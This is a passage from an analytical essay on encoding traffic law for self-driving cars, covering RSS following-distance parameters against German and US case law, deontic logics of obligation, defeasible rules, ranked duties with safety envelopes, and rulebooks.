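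RSS agrees with the case law in some respects. According to Haufe, German courts do not blame drivers if the gap is too short only for a moment because the vehicle ahead braked or changed lanes, although the courts disagree about how long the gap must stay too short before the driver is at fault. RSS is stricter than the Florida courts, which may lift the presumption against the rear driver when the front vehicle stopped unexpectedly. Under RSS, the rear driver has to allow for any braking up to b_max.

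RSS also lacks the German exception for a compelling reason to brake. If b_max is 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child while too close to the car behind has not made the proper response towards that car.

### What one parameter changes

The 83 metres in the example exceed both common rules of thumb, which at 108 km/h give 60 metres (a two-second gap) and 54 metres (half the speedometer reading). German penalties apply to much shorter gaps. Under the schedule of fines published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a driver going faster than 100 km/h pays €75 for a gap of less than half the half-speedometer distance, or 27 metres at 108 km/h, and faces a one-month driving ban for a gap of less than three tenths of it, or about 16 metres.

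The table below sets these distances beside the RSS formula. Only the rear car's minimum braking differs between the RSS rows.

| Standard at 108 km/h | Gap in metres | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, minimum braking 4 m/s² | 83 | 2.8 |
| Two-second rule | 60 | 2.0 |
| RSS, minimum braking 5 m/s² | 58 | 1.9 |
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 | 1.8 |
| Minimum on fast roads, German courts | 45 | 1.5 |
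| RSS, minimum braking 6 m/s² | 42 | 1.4 |
| German fines start below | 27 | 0.9 |
| Endangering distance, German courts, below | 24 | 0.8 |
| RSS, minimum braking 8 m/s² | 21 | 0.7 |
| German driving ban starts below | 16 | 0.5 |

At 4 m/s² the formula requires a gap nearly twice the German courts' minimum, and at 8 m/s² it permits one that those courts treat as endangering. The same proof covers every RSS row, so it doesn't establish which gap is reasonable. Most of the legal judgement now lies in choosing the parameters.

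Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the parameters control the trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to set them. If b_max were infinite, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the example distance would rise to 139 metres. They also suggest different values for wet, icy and snowy roads, whereas the rules of thumb have no separate values for these conditions. A Swiss cantonal court, the Obergericht (2010), described the half-speedometer rule as applying to dry roads and normal traffic.

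### Where the values come from

*Parameter Discussion* explains the starting values in Intel's RSS software. The response time is one second for the automated car and two seconds for everyone else. The maximum acceleration is 3.5 m/s², and the two braking values are 4 and 8 m/s², which come from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools. With these values, the minimum following distance at 108 km/h is 116 metres.

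Intel calls the values suggestions, and each is open to dispute. It notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², which would lengthen the 83 metres in the example to 102. The German Road Safety Council's *Praxishilfen zur Verkehrssicherheit Abstand* puts the reaction time of a highly attentive person at about 0.8 seconds, well below Intel's two seconds.

Intel worked backwards to set its values for sideways acceleration and braking, looking for ones that would let two cars 2 metres wide pass in lanes 3 metres wide. If the two values were equal, both would have to stay below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would take almost eight seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. These numbers make ordinary traffic possible, but they are not estimates of how sharply people steer.

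The industry took the question to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) reports that the IEEE project first aimed to define a formal model of safe decision-making, with RSS as Intel's initial contribution. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846-2022, is much more modest and contains a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). When one car follows another, the relevant assumption is the maximum braking of the vehicle ahead.

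*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for testing conformity, does not say how the automated car itself should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. The standard therefore lacks the "utopia" result, which is probably the most attractive feature of RSS.

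The standard also covers only what the automated car may assume about other road users. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a complementary framework for what those road users may reasonably expect from the car. The IEEE has approved an amendment to the standard, and in 2024 it approved a recommended practice that includes ways to choose values for the car's assumptions.

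Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to find values for the limits from recorded traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. The video covered 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four kinds of encounter and recorded the most extreme behaviour of the other road users. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s² across 328 cases, and the hardest by a cyclist ahead was 2.46 m/s² across 132 cases.

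A limit of 2.01 m/s² is about a quarter of Intel's value of 8 m/s². With Intel's other parameters, a car at 50 km/h that relied on the lower limit would need a gap of only about 10 metres, compared with 41 metres at Intel's value. At 10 metres, the rear car would hit the car ahead if that car braked at 8 m/s², even if the rear car braked just as hard after its one-second response time. The three hours of campus traffic contained no emergency stop by a vehicle with another close behind, and the maximum of a small sample usually misses rare events.

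Other researchers also use recordings. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, proposes a method for calibrating RSS on data from everyday driving. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, by IAM, an Arizona institute whose members include Mobileye, describes a project to find representative values in existing American datasets.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting the movements of other vehicles, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from vehicles' past trajectories. These choices may make the forecasts more realistic and less cautious. They would be awkward as a standard of care, because the required gap would depend on how the surrounding drivers had recently behaved.

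### Longer gaps than the courts require

One objection to RSS is that it demands more than the law does. In *Annahme von Vorsatz bei Unterschreitung des erforderlichen Abstandes* (BayObLG, 2019), Bavaria's highest court found a driver negligent for following another car at 129 km/h with a gap of 19 metres, and imposed a €160 fine and a one-month driving ban. The half-speedometer distance was about 65 metres, and RSS with the example parameters would require about 112.

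The court also held that judges can normally infer intent only when the gap is as small as two tenths of the half-speedometer distance (about 13 metres in this case). German law thus has several thresholds with different consequences, while RSS has only one, between safe and unsafe.

Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and drive at 108 km/h, a lane can carry about 1,230 an hour at the RSS distance of 83 metres and about 1,830 at the half-speedometer distance. Intel saw a similar problem at city speeds. With a two-second response time, the required distance at 50 km/h is about 40 metres, or about 80 if the rear car might accelerate at 4 m/s², while the customary German gap is 25 metres. Intel concluded that the parameters might need adjusting.

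Defenders of RSS can point to the wording of § 4(1) of the German StVO, which generally requires a gap large enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. This is very close to the RSS definition, and the courts' 1.5 seconds can be seen as a rough approximation of it that police can measure.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect automated cars to react faster and brake harder than people, which would justify a higher b_min and a shorter gap. Intel's software instead applies the same acceleration and braking values to every car, partly because other road users cannot know what the automated car intends. The objection seems to apply more to particular parameter values than to the formula.

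### Foreseeable behaviour and reasonable care

A more serious objection is that RSS assumes the answer to the legal question. Its proof requires someone to decide first what other road users might reasonably do, and that is a large part of what a court considers when judging whether a driver took reasonable care.

Certad and colleagues count behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Braking at 12 m/s² is technically possible and surely happens now and then, so this definition could support a b_max of 12, yet three hours of recordings gave a limit of 2. Even when the rate of occurrence is known, someone still has to decide how rare an event must be before a careful driver may ignore it.

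RSS can require less care toward pedestrians than the law does. If a pedestrian is standing at a crossing and facing a red light, the car has priority, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it can drive at normal speed without accounting for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible. But under both the Uniform Vehicle Code and North Carolina's jury instruction, a driver with the right of way still owes the pedestrian due care. A developer could bring RSS closer to this legal duty by giving children priority, for example, or by assuming they might run into the road.

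The researchers' best reply is that every driver relies on such assumptions and that RSS at least writes them down. A regulator can then debate a value for b_max before anyone crashes. That is an advantage for manufacturers, but it does not show that the chosen value is reasonable.

D'Amato and colleagues, who rank a driver's duties, identify another gap in RSS, which does not specifically address conflicts between obeying the traffic code and avoiding harm to people.

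### Dependence on perception

The proof also assumes that the car has accurate data on the positions and speeds of other road users. In the example, if the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated distance is almost 8 metres too short. The software must also account for how slippery the road is, because a car on ice may be unable to reach b_min.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, with at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem failed about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate such a design, which is far more practical than a billion hours on the road. But the calculation depends on independence, and heavy snow can impair cameras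 and laser sensors together.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical side of RSS, cites an extension called PURSS that accounts for uncertainty in the car's perception.

### A manufacturer's definition of blame

Mobileye says that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". Whether this is true depends on how "cause" is defined, and Mobileye wrote the definition. Mobileye also sells driving systems, so it has an interest in which accidents count as caused by the car.

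In the clearest example, a car pulls out of a side road into the path of a car with priority. If the car with priority had room to stop but didn't, it can bear all the responsibility under RSS. Mobileye concedes that people would often put some of the blame on the driver who pulled out, but replies that RSS never clears an automated car that people would blame, because an automated car will not rely on having priority.

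This reply works only when the automated car has priority. When the car pulls out, which Mobileye says it can do assertively, it may be blameless under RSS even though people would partly blame it.

Mobileye tested the soundness of RSS on 37 types of pre-crash situation that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA had drawn from 2004 crash data. These types represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. Mobileye wanted to show that whenever a driver's response is proper under RSS, a person would also judge it proper. The range of situations is impressive, but the human judgements seem to be Mobileye's own. A comparison with court decisions, or with the judgements of people outside the company, would be much stronger evidence.

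But Mobileye's influence has limits. The company published its definitions, so critics can find cases like the one at the side road more easily than they could with a secret planner. It also says that industry and standards bodies should choose the parameters together, probably with help from regulators. IEEE (2022) reports that the chair of the 2846 working group stepped down that year for a new position at Intel, leaving an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber to run the group. The standard concerns assumptions about other road users and does not adopt the RSS rules on blame. Unless a legislature adopts those rules, a court hearing a negligence claim is free to disagree with them.

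## Reasoning about obligations, permissions and exceptions

Under RSS, a driver whose gap has become too short must brake until the gap is safe again. Traffic law has many duties like this, which arise only once something has gone wrong. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951 to reason about duties and permissions. Researchers who apply it to driving argue that "the car ought to stay in its lane" does not mean "the car always stays in its lane", because drivers can break a duty and the law still requires something of them afterwards.

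### Why "ought" does not mean "always"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give the reason in one line. If □p means "p is necessarily true" and Op means "p ought to be true", then

□p → p is valid, but Op → p is not.

Whatever is necessary (□) is true, but drivers sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. The temporal operator G, which means "at every moment from now on", is like □ in this respect. Whatever it applies to must be true now, because "from now on" includes the present moment.

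Suppose a program stores the duty to stay in lane as the fact G stay_in_lane, and the car then drifts out. The program now holds two contradictory statements, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. It could infer that the car should return to its lane, or equally well that it should speed up.

The Munich researchers avoid this problem because they use their formulas as tests, so a breach only makes the formula false. An engineer can also write a repair duty by hand, such as G(out_of_lane → F[0,5] in_lane), which requires the car to return to its lane within five seconds. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, an earlier version of their work, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) acknowledge that such rules are possible but object that a designer has to build in each one. Their case against temporal logic is therefore weaker than the one-line proof suggests,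 because it rests mostly on the work involved and the risk of forgetting a rule.

### Deriving obligations from better and worse futures

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. It derives a car's obligations from a model of what could happen next:

1. Time branches. Several futures are possible at each moment, and a "history" is one complete path through the tree.
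2. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the car has taken it. Braking rules out some histories but leaves many open, because the car does not control other drivers.
3. The car "sees to it that" A if A is true in every history its action leaves open. It "deliberately" sees to it that A if, in addition, A was not bound to happen anyway.
4. The designer gives every history a value. One action dominates another if it leads to better histories whatever the other road users do. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.
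5. The car ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. It is permitted to see to it that A if it has no obligation to see to it that A is false.

The obligation ⊙[α cstit: A] holds when K ⊆ |A| for every optimal action K, where α is the car and |A| is the set of histories in which A is true. The abbreviation "cstit" stands for "Chellas sees to it that", after the logician Brian Chellas, and "dstit" is the deliberate version.

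The 2020 paper applies this to a car stuck behind a slower one on a road with oncoming traffic. Suppose staying behind has a value of 10, overtaking and getting back in time has 5, and overtaking and hitting an oncoming car has 0. Staying behind is the only optimal action, so the car ought not to overtake. If it overtakes anyway, only the histories with values 5 and 0 remain. The optimal action is now to return to the lane, so the car acquires an obligation to do so, without a designer having to write that obligation down.

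The method also produces unwanted obligations. Anything true in every optimal history becomes obligatory, so if staying behind happens to keep the motor's energy use below some level, the car ought to keep it there. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give this example and accept it. A traffic court would not recognise such a duty, so an engineer cannot treat every obligation derived in the logic as a legal requirement.

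Obligations also change over time. If a person ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that this pattern always holds if the person has acted optimally so far. After a suboptimal action it may fail, because the best remaining option may no longer include what the person originally had to do. A car's obligations after a breach therefore depend on the values its designer chose. This works well for a driver who has started an unwise overtaking manoeuvre, but less well for duties such as stopping after a collision, which legislators impose directly and a designer would have to reproduce by choosing suitable values.

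### The RSS rules as obligations

To test the logic on a real proposal, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated some of the common-sense rules behind RSS. For "do not hit someone from behind", with φ meaning "the car hits the car ahead", they offer two readings:

- Prevent the crash: ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ].
- Refrain from causing it: ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]].

If another driver cuts in so close that a crash is unavoidable, the car's obligation to prevent the crash lapses. The obligation to refrain from deliberately causing it remains, but the car meets it automatically, because nobody can deliberately bring about something that will happen anyway. In 2020 the same two researchers had said that the obligation to prevent the crash stayed in force even though the car could not meet it. Their later account, in which it lapses, fits the definition of an obligation better.

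The two readings also differ in ordinary traffic. Over a long drive, no action can guarantee that there will never be a crash, so the obligation to prevent one is too demanding. The obligation to refrain excludes only actions that make a crash certain. A car that follows another at a distance of one metre satisfies the obligation to refrain, because in some histories the car ahead never brakes. The logic has no probabilities, so it cannot represent the difference between a slight risk and a near certainty. The size of the risk is much of what a court considers when it asks whether a driver took reasonable care. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest leaving the avoidance of crashes to a faster, lower-level controller.

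"Right of way is given, not taken" was harder to formalize. A car takes the right of way if it proceeds when someone else has not yielded. The obvious formula therefore obliges each car to see to it that either it does not proceed or everyone else yields. If a car is skidding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding, the first alternative is impossible, so the car becomes obliged to see to it that everyone else yields. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable because the car has no control over the others.

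The replacement formula obliges a car always to see to it that it does not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way. A further obligation requires the whole group of cars to grant somebody the right of way, since otherwise traffic would come to a standstill. But the repair does not seem to work. "If not granted, then does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "granted or does not proceed", so a skidding car again ends up with an obligation to secure the right of way. The example shows that a formula that looks harmless can have unintended consequences, and that a proof can expose them.

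Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out two of the five rules, on limited visibility and on avoiding crashes where possible, as too vague to formalise. The one-line versions are too vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already defined both rules in detail. For limited visibility, a car must assume that any hidden position might contain another road user moving at any speed up to a limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority. A car pulling out past a building must therefore approach slowly enough to cope with a hidden car travelling at that limit, but need not allow for a faster one.

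They also added their own rule that a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. They based it on the requirement that RSS be useful in traffic. In 2020 they wrote this as an obligation not to insist on waiting, and in 2021 as a permission. The permission seems closer to the original text, which rejects a definition of care that would force every car to wait.

### Does RSS let a car facilitate other people's crashes?

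Under RSS, a car works out its proper response to each nearby car separately. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this allows it to help cause a crash between two others. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly may make the driver behind brake too, and that driver may then be hit from behind by a third. Or a car may cut across two lanes and startle a driver, who swerves into someone else.

Let φ now mean "two other cars crash". A car facilitates the crash if it deliberately sees to it that φ, and refrains from facilitating the crash if it deliberately sees to it that it does not facilitate it. They interpret RSS as permitting a car to refrain from refraining. In this logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to facilitating the crash, so on this interpretation RSS permits a car to facilitate it.

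The equivalence is a theorem, but the description of RSS is doubtful. The two remarks cited from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues only explain why calculating the responses separately never produces a conflict. Neither is about whether a car may contribute to a crash between others. Other parts of the model restrict such conduct by limiting swerving and hard braking and by forbidding a car to emerge from a hidden position at an unreasonable speed.

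The formula for "facilitate" is also too strong, because in DAU, seeing to it that something happens means guaranteeing it. A driver who brakes repeatedly does not guarantee a crash between the two cars behind, since the crash also depends on how those cars react. The proof is about a car that forces a crash, so it does not cover the examples, in which a car only makes a crash more likely.

RSS is still open to the narrower objection that it lets a car brake hard for no reason, up to the maximum braking rate, although § 4(1) of the German StVO forbids this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe a car that swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, so that the car behind sees the obstacle too late and hits it. The swerving car broke RSS by not responding properly to the stationary vehicle, but it was not part of the collision, and they say it is unclear whether it can be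 blamed for the crash.

### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that checks which obligations a given design has. They tried it on Alain Girault's controller for entering and leaving a highway, published in 2004, which they modelled as an automaton with a weight on each transition. The program computes the best and worst values each available action could lead to, and discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst. It then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the condition being tested.

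The controller could reach the highway, could reach the exit within four time steps, and had at least one possible future without a collision. But it was obliged to avoid collisions, even at the next time step, only in the state where the car had safely given up trying to merge. In every other state, a reckless driver could hit the car, so no action guaranteed safety. The researchers conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the whole group of cars. A lawyer would more likely conclude that the definition of obligation is wrong for this purpose, since drivers owe a duty of care even when someone else might crash into them.

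They then modified the controller by including a second car's choices in the model, removing most of the transitions that led to a collision, and giving the merging car the option of not yielding. When yielding had a large enough weight, the car did have an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost this obligation and gained a permission to drive aggressively. In another variant, an ambulance lost its permission to leave the highway early when the weights favoured considerate cruising.

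Engineers could use such a check when they tune a planner, because it is hard to see from a list of weights which duties a change has removed. But they cannot use it to find out which duties the law imposes.

### Rules with exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general duty and then list exceptions, which can be added to a temporal logic formula one at a time. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke begin with the rule that a car at a red light must stop before the line. They then add an alternative that allows the car to cross the line if a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it. A car that stays where it is and blocks the ambulance also satisfies the new formula, so the formula captures the permission to cross but not the duty to make way.

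Defeasible deontic logic keeps the general rule and the exception apart. A defeasible rule holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used this logic for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, where people drive on the left. Rule 141 forbids most drivers to overtake a vehicle on its left, with some exceptions. In simplified form, with F for "forbidden" and P for "permitted", it could look like this:

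- r₁: vehicle ahead ⇒ F(overtake on the left)
- r₂: multi-lane road, marked lane to the left, safe to overtake there ⇒ P(overtake on the left)
- r₃: vehicle ahead is turning right and signalling ⇒ P(overtake on the left)
- Priorities: r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally". When a car comes up behind another, r₁ applies and overtaking on the left is forbidden. If the car ahead is turning right with its indicator on, r₃ also applies and defeats r₁. If the sensors have not detected an indicator, r₃ does not apply and the prohibition stands, which is a sensible default. When legislators add an exception, an engineer adds a rule and a priority without changing r₁.

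A rule can also apply when another duty has been breached, for instance "gap too short ⇒ O(drop back)", where O means "obligatory". The duty to keep a proper gap still holds, without contradiction. Unlike in DAU, someone has to write the duty to drop back, but it can then follow the wording of the law.

According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), Bhuiyan tested whether the encoded rules correctly determined when overtaking was safe. The system collected facts about the surroundings in an ontology, a structured description of objects and their relations. Bhuiyan simulated several overtaking manoeuvres and had domain experts interpret them, which is a better check than having the programmers judge their own rules. But a simulator can supply facts that a real car's sensors might miss, and a safe manoeuvre can still be illegal. Manas and Paschke add that the Queensland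 encoding covers only explicit norms, such as written rules, signs and markings, and not the customs drivers learn from experience.

### What Dutch traffic law requires of a design

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* also cites Prakken, who examined the challenges that Dutch traffic law poses for AI. The Dutch rules are fairly concrete, and they include instructions for resolving many of the conflicts between them. Traffic signs take priority over the general rules, traffic lights over signs that regulate right of way, and a police officer's instructions over all of these. For example, drivers must not block a junction, but they must stop there if an officer orders them to.

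Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, can override almost any other provision. The Act outranks the detailed regulations, so Article 5 creates an unwritten exception whenever following a detailed rule would be dangerous. It also covers conduct that no detailed rule mentions. For example, California police once stopped a Google car that was holding up a queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. In the Netherlands, this would have breached Article 5.

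An engineer therefore cannot match each behaviour of the car to a single article and tick it off. Whether the behaviour is lawful depends on all the rules that apply and on their priorities. This matters for each of the main ways to build a law-abiding car:

- The engineers can design the car so that it cannot break the rules, and prove this before it drives. They need a formal version of the law, including its priorities, to prove anything against. The proof becomes harder as the car meets more kinds of situation.
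- They can give the car the rules and let it reason about them on the road. It then has to judge its own next action within moments, whereas most legal software helps people to assess a case at leisure.
- They can train the car on examples of lawful driving. This requires no legal reasoning in the car, but the engineers still need an explicit version of the law to test the result and to update the car when the law changes.

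Defeasible logic suits the written priorities well, but liability law is harder to encode. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure, and the courts rarely accept that it was. They expect motorists to anticipate a cyclist without lights or a pedestrian who suddenly crosses, which a car that followed only the detailed rules would not do.

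### Words that nobody has defined

All these logics operate on symbols that someone still has to define. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translate "do not cut in recklessly" as an obligation to see to it that, if a cut-in happens, it is not reckless. This simplifies to "never cut in recklessly", which restates the original rule and leaves "recklessly" undefined. In Rizaldi's terms, they have codified the rule without concretising it. Queensland's Rule 141 has the same problem, because one of its exceptions depends on whether the car can overtake safely.

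Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that they left out the physics on purpose, because they analyse the part of the software that chooses a manoeuvre and want conclusions that hold however a lower-level planner carries it out. This is a fair defence of their results on the structure of the rules. The problem with the right of way, for instance, does not depend on any distance or speed. But to obey a prohibition on reckless cut-ins, a car also needs software that can detect when a cut-in is reckless.

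The problem goes well beyond these two projects. Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, write that many difficulties in formalising concrete regulations remain unsolved despite a long tradition of research. In the same volume, Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center report on formalising part of German traffic law, and regard ensuring that a rule has the same meaning in the system as in law as a central problem. A better logic of obligation does little to solve this, because a formula can have the right structure and still contain a badly defined word.

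An engineer could combine the approaches by taking the definition of "reckless" from RSS. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the RSS principles are themselves informal, and that researchers have to turn them into exact conditions for each driving scenario. The engineer could then define a reckless cut-in as one that leaves another car less than the RSS safe distance. The software could test for that, but the prohibition would depend on RSS's disputed values for reaction time and braking.

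## Ranking legal duties when they conflict

Even well-defined duties can conflict. If a cyclist swerves in front of a car, the only way to avoid a collision may be to cross a double yellow line, which the traffic code forbids. D'Amato and colleagues, from Ford and Stanford University, think American law already determines which duty takes priority in such an emergency, and that developers only have to translate that priority into engineering requirements.

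They consider conflicts between the traffic code and the duty of care, as in this case, and conflicts between duties owed to different people. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with team member Chris Gerdes, the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law. The researchers wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic law.

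### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Texas has written this defence into its criminal code, while in some other states it comes from case law. Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions, which D'Amato and colleagues use as their model:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
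2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threat was real, imminent and impending.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused by the offence.

A driver who crosses into an empty lane to avoid a cyclist easily meets the sixth condition, because crossing the line hurts nobody. If the driver cannot see whether the lane is empty, a court may find the same manoeuvre negligent.

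The researchers support their view with court decisions. In People v. Morris (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, Judge Yegan wrote that a citizen cannot be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The court in Leming v. Texas treated a prudent departure from the lane as no offence at all, so it did not need the defence. Under the notes to California's jury instruction on reasonable care, the duty of care can even require swerving.

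These sources support leaving the lane to avoid a collision, but they give little support for a complete ranking of duties. Morris was about a medical emergency, and the provision in Leming already allowed for what is "practical".

### Four principles

D'Amato and colleagues turn the law into four principles for an ADS:

- **Principle 0, duty of care.** The ADS must maintain a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach the duty owed to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
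- **Principle 1, avoiding harm.** The ADS must set aside a provision of the traffic code if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, and the ADS predicts greater harm from following the code. The manoeuvre must not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A, explicit rules.** In all other cases, the ADS must obey explicit traffic rules. For example, it must keep to the speed limit while changing lanes.
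- **Principle 2B, ambiguous rules.** Where a rule calls for judgement, the ADS should choose manoeuvres that help it or other road users to make progress, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. If the code lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an "obstruction", the ADS may count a double-parked van as one.

The first two principles rank above the others. Principles 2A and 2B are not ranked against each other, because they apply to different provisions.

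Principle 1 is narrower than the necessity defence in that it covers only imminent collisions. An ADS carrying a passenger who is bleeding to death would therefore have to keep to the speed limit, although Judge Yegan would not have expected that of a human driver.

It is wider in another respect. Drivers who intentionally caused an emergency cannot plead necessity, but D'Amato and colleagues want the car to avoid the collision even if the car created the danger. They think avoiding injury is still the ethical choice, whether or not the defence would later succeed in court.

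### Three envelopes around the car

To apply the principles, the motion planner has to detect when a duty is at risk. D'Amato and colleagues define three nested regions around the car, which they call envelopes. Their sizes can vary with speed, weather, road surface and the kind of road user nearby.

The outermost is the ride comfort envelope. As long as other road users stay outside it, the car can respond to them without harsh braking or steering. Manufacturers may set its size to suit their brand's driving style.

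The duty of care envelope lies inside it and is the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. Its size depends on how hard the car can brake and steer in the current conditions, what other people can reasonably be expected to do, and the traffic code. The innermost envelope is the collision envelope, with a size of zero plus a buffer for uncertainty about where things are.

The planner predicts whether anyone will enter these envelopes in the lanes it intends to use. Its requirements depend on the answer:

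| Prediction | What the planner must do |
|---|---|
| Nobody will enter the duty of care envelope | Follow the code, and keep others outside the comfort envelope if possible |
| Someone will enter the duty of care envelope, but there will be no collision | Follow the code, keep the required distance from everyone else, and restore the distance to this road user within a reasonable time |
| There will be a collision | Avoid it lawfully if possible; otherwise break the code, but keep the required distance from everyone else |
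| No permitted plan avoids the collision | Brake and steer as hard as necessary to lessen it, still keeping the required distance from everyone else |

If the sensors fail, the planner keeps following the requirements that applied just before the failure and treats any hazard as still present.

Under this design, the planner drops its requirements in a fixed order, so there is always an action it can take, even when another driver cuts in. If the cut-in doesn't create an imminent collision, the second row applies, and the planner may not break the traffic code to recover the gap.

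A plan that breaks the code must also return to lawful driving, or reach a safe state, before the end of the planning period, which lasts about ten seconds. Otherwise the planner could avoid one collision by steering into another that would happen just after the period ends.

### A cyclist beside a double yellow line

In the interview, Gerdes uses the example of a cyclist. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 72 km/h on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. A cyclist riding in the same direction at 18 km/h swerves into its lane 16 metres ahead. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and can brake at 8 m/s².

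The car is approaching the cyclist at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 4.5 metres before the brakes act, and by another 14.1 metres before the car has slowed to the cyclist's speed. The gap is shorter than the total of 18.6 metres, so braking alone leads to a collision at a relative speed of about 23 km/h.

If the car steers instead, it has about 0.77 seconds before it reaches the cyclist. Accelerating sideways at 6 m/s², it can move about 1.8 metres in that time. Suppose this is just enough to miss the cyclist but puts the car a metre over the line.

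If the opposite lane is clear, the planner reaches its decision in three steps:

1. It looks for a lawful plan that avoids the collision and keeps the required distance from everyone, including the cyclist. There is none, because the cyclist is already too close.
2. It drops the required distance to the cyclist. There is still no plan, because neither braking nor steering within the lane is enough.
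3. It considers plans that break the code. Crossing the line avoids the collision, brings nobody else into the duty of care envelope, and lets the car return to its lane a few seconds later. The planner chooses this plan.

Suppose a car is coming the other way. The first two steps are the same. In the third, crossing the line would bring the oncoming car into the duty of care envelope, so the planner rejects the swerve, even if it predicts that the two cars would narrowly miss each other. The self-driving car brakes as hard as it can, steers within its lane, and may hit the cyclist.

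Gerdes argues in the Stanford HAI interview that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, and that drivers who follow the rules should be able to travel safely. The car still owes the cyclist a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid the collision without involving anyone else.

A similar situation occurred in Romania, where a Tesla swerved around a fallen person and hit an oncoming car, according to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026). The principles would have forbidden that swerve if the planner had detected the oncoming car.

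### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) provide the mathematics for such rankings in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a violation score r(x) ≥ 0, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. The researchers pay particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break a rule. If a speed limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has had to speed briefly can't lower its score by slowing down again. The researchers suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

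The rules are also ranked by priority, though two rules may rank equally or their relative rank may be left open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

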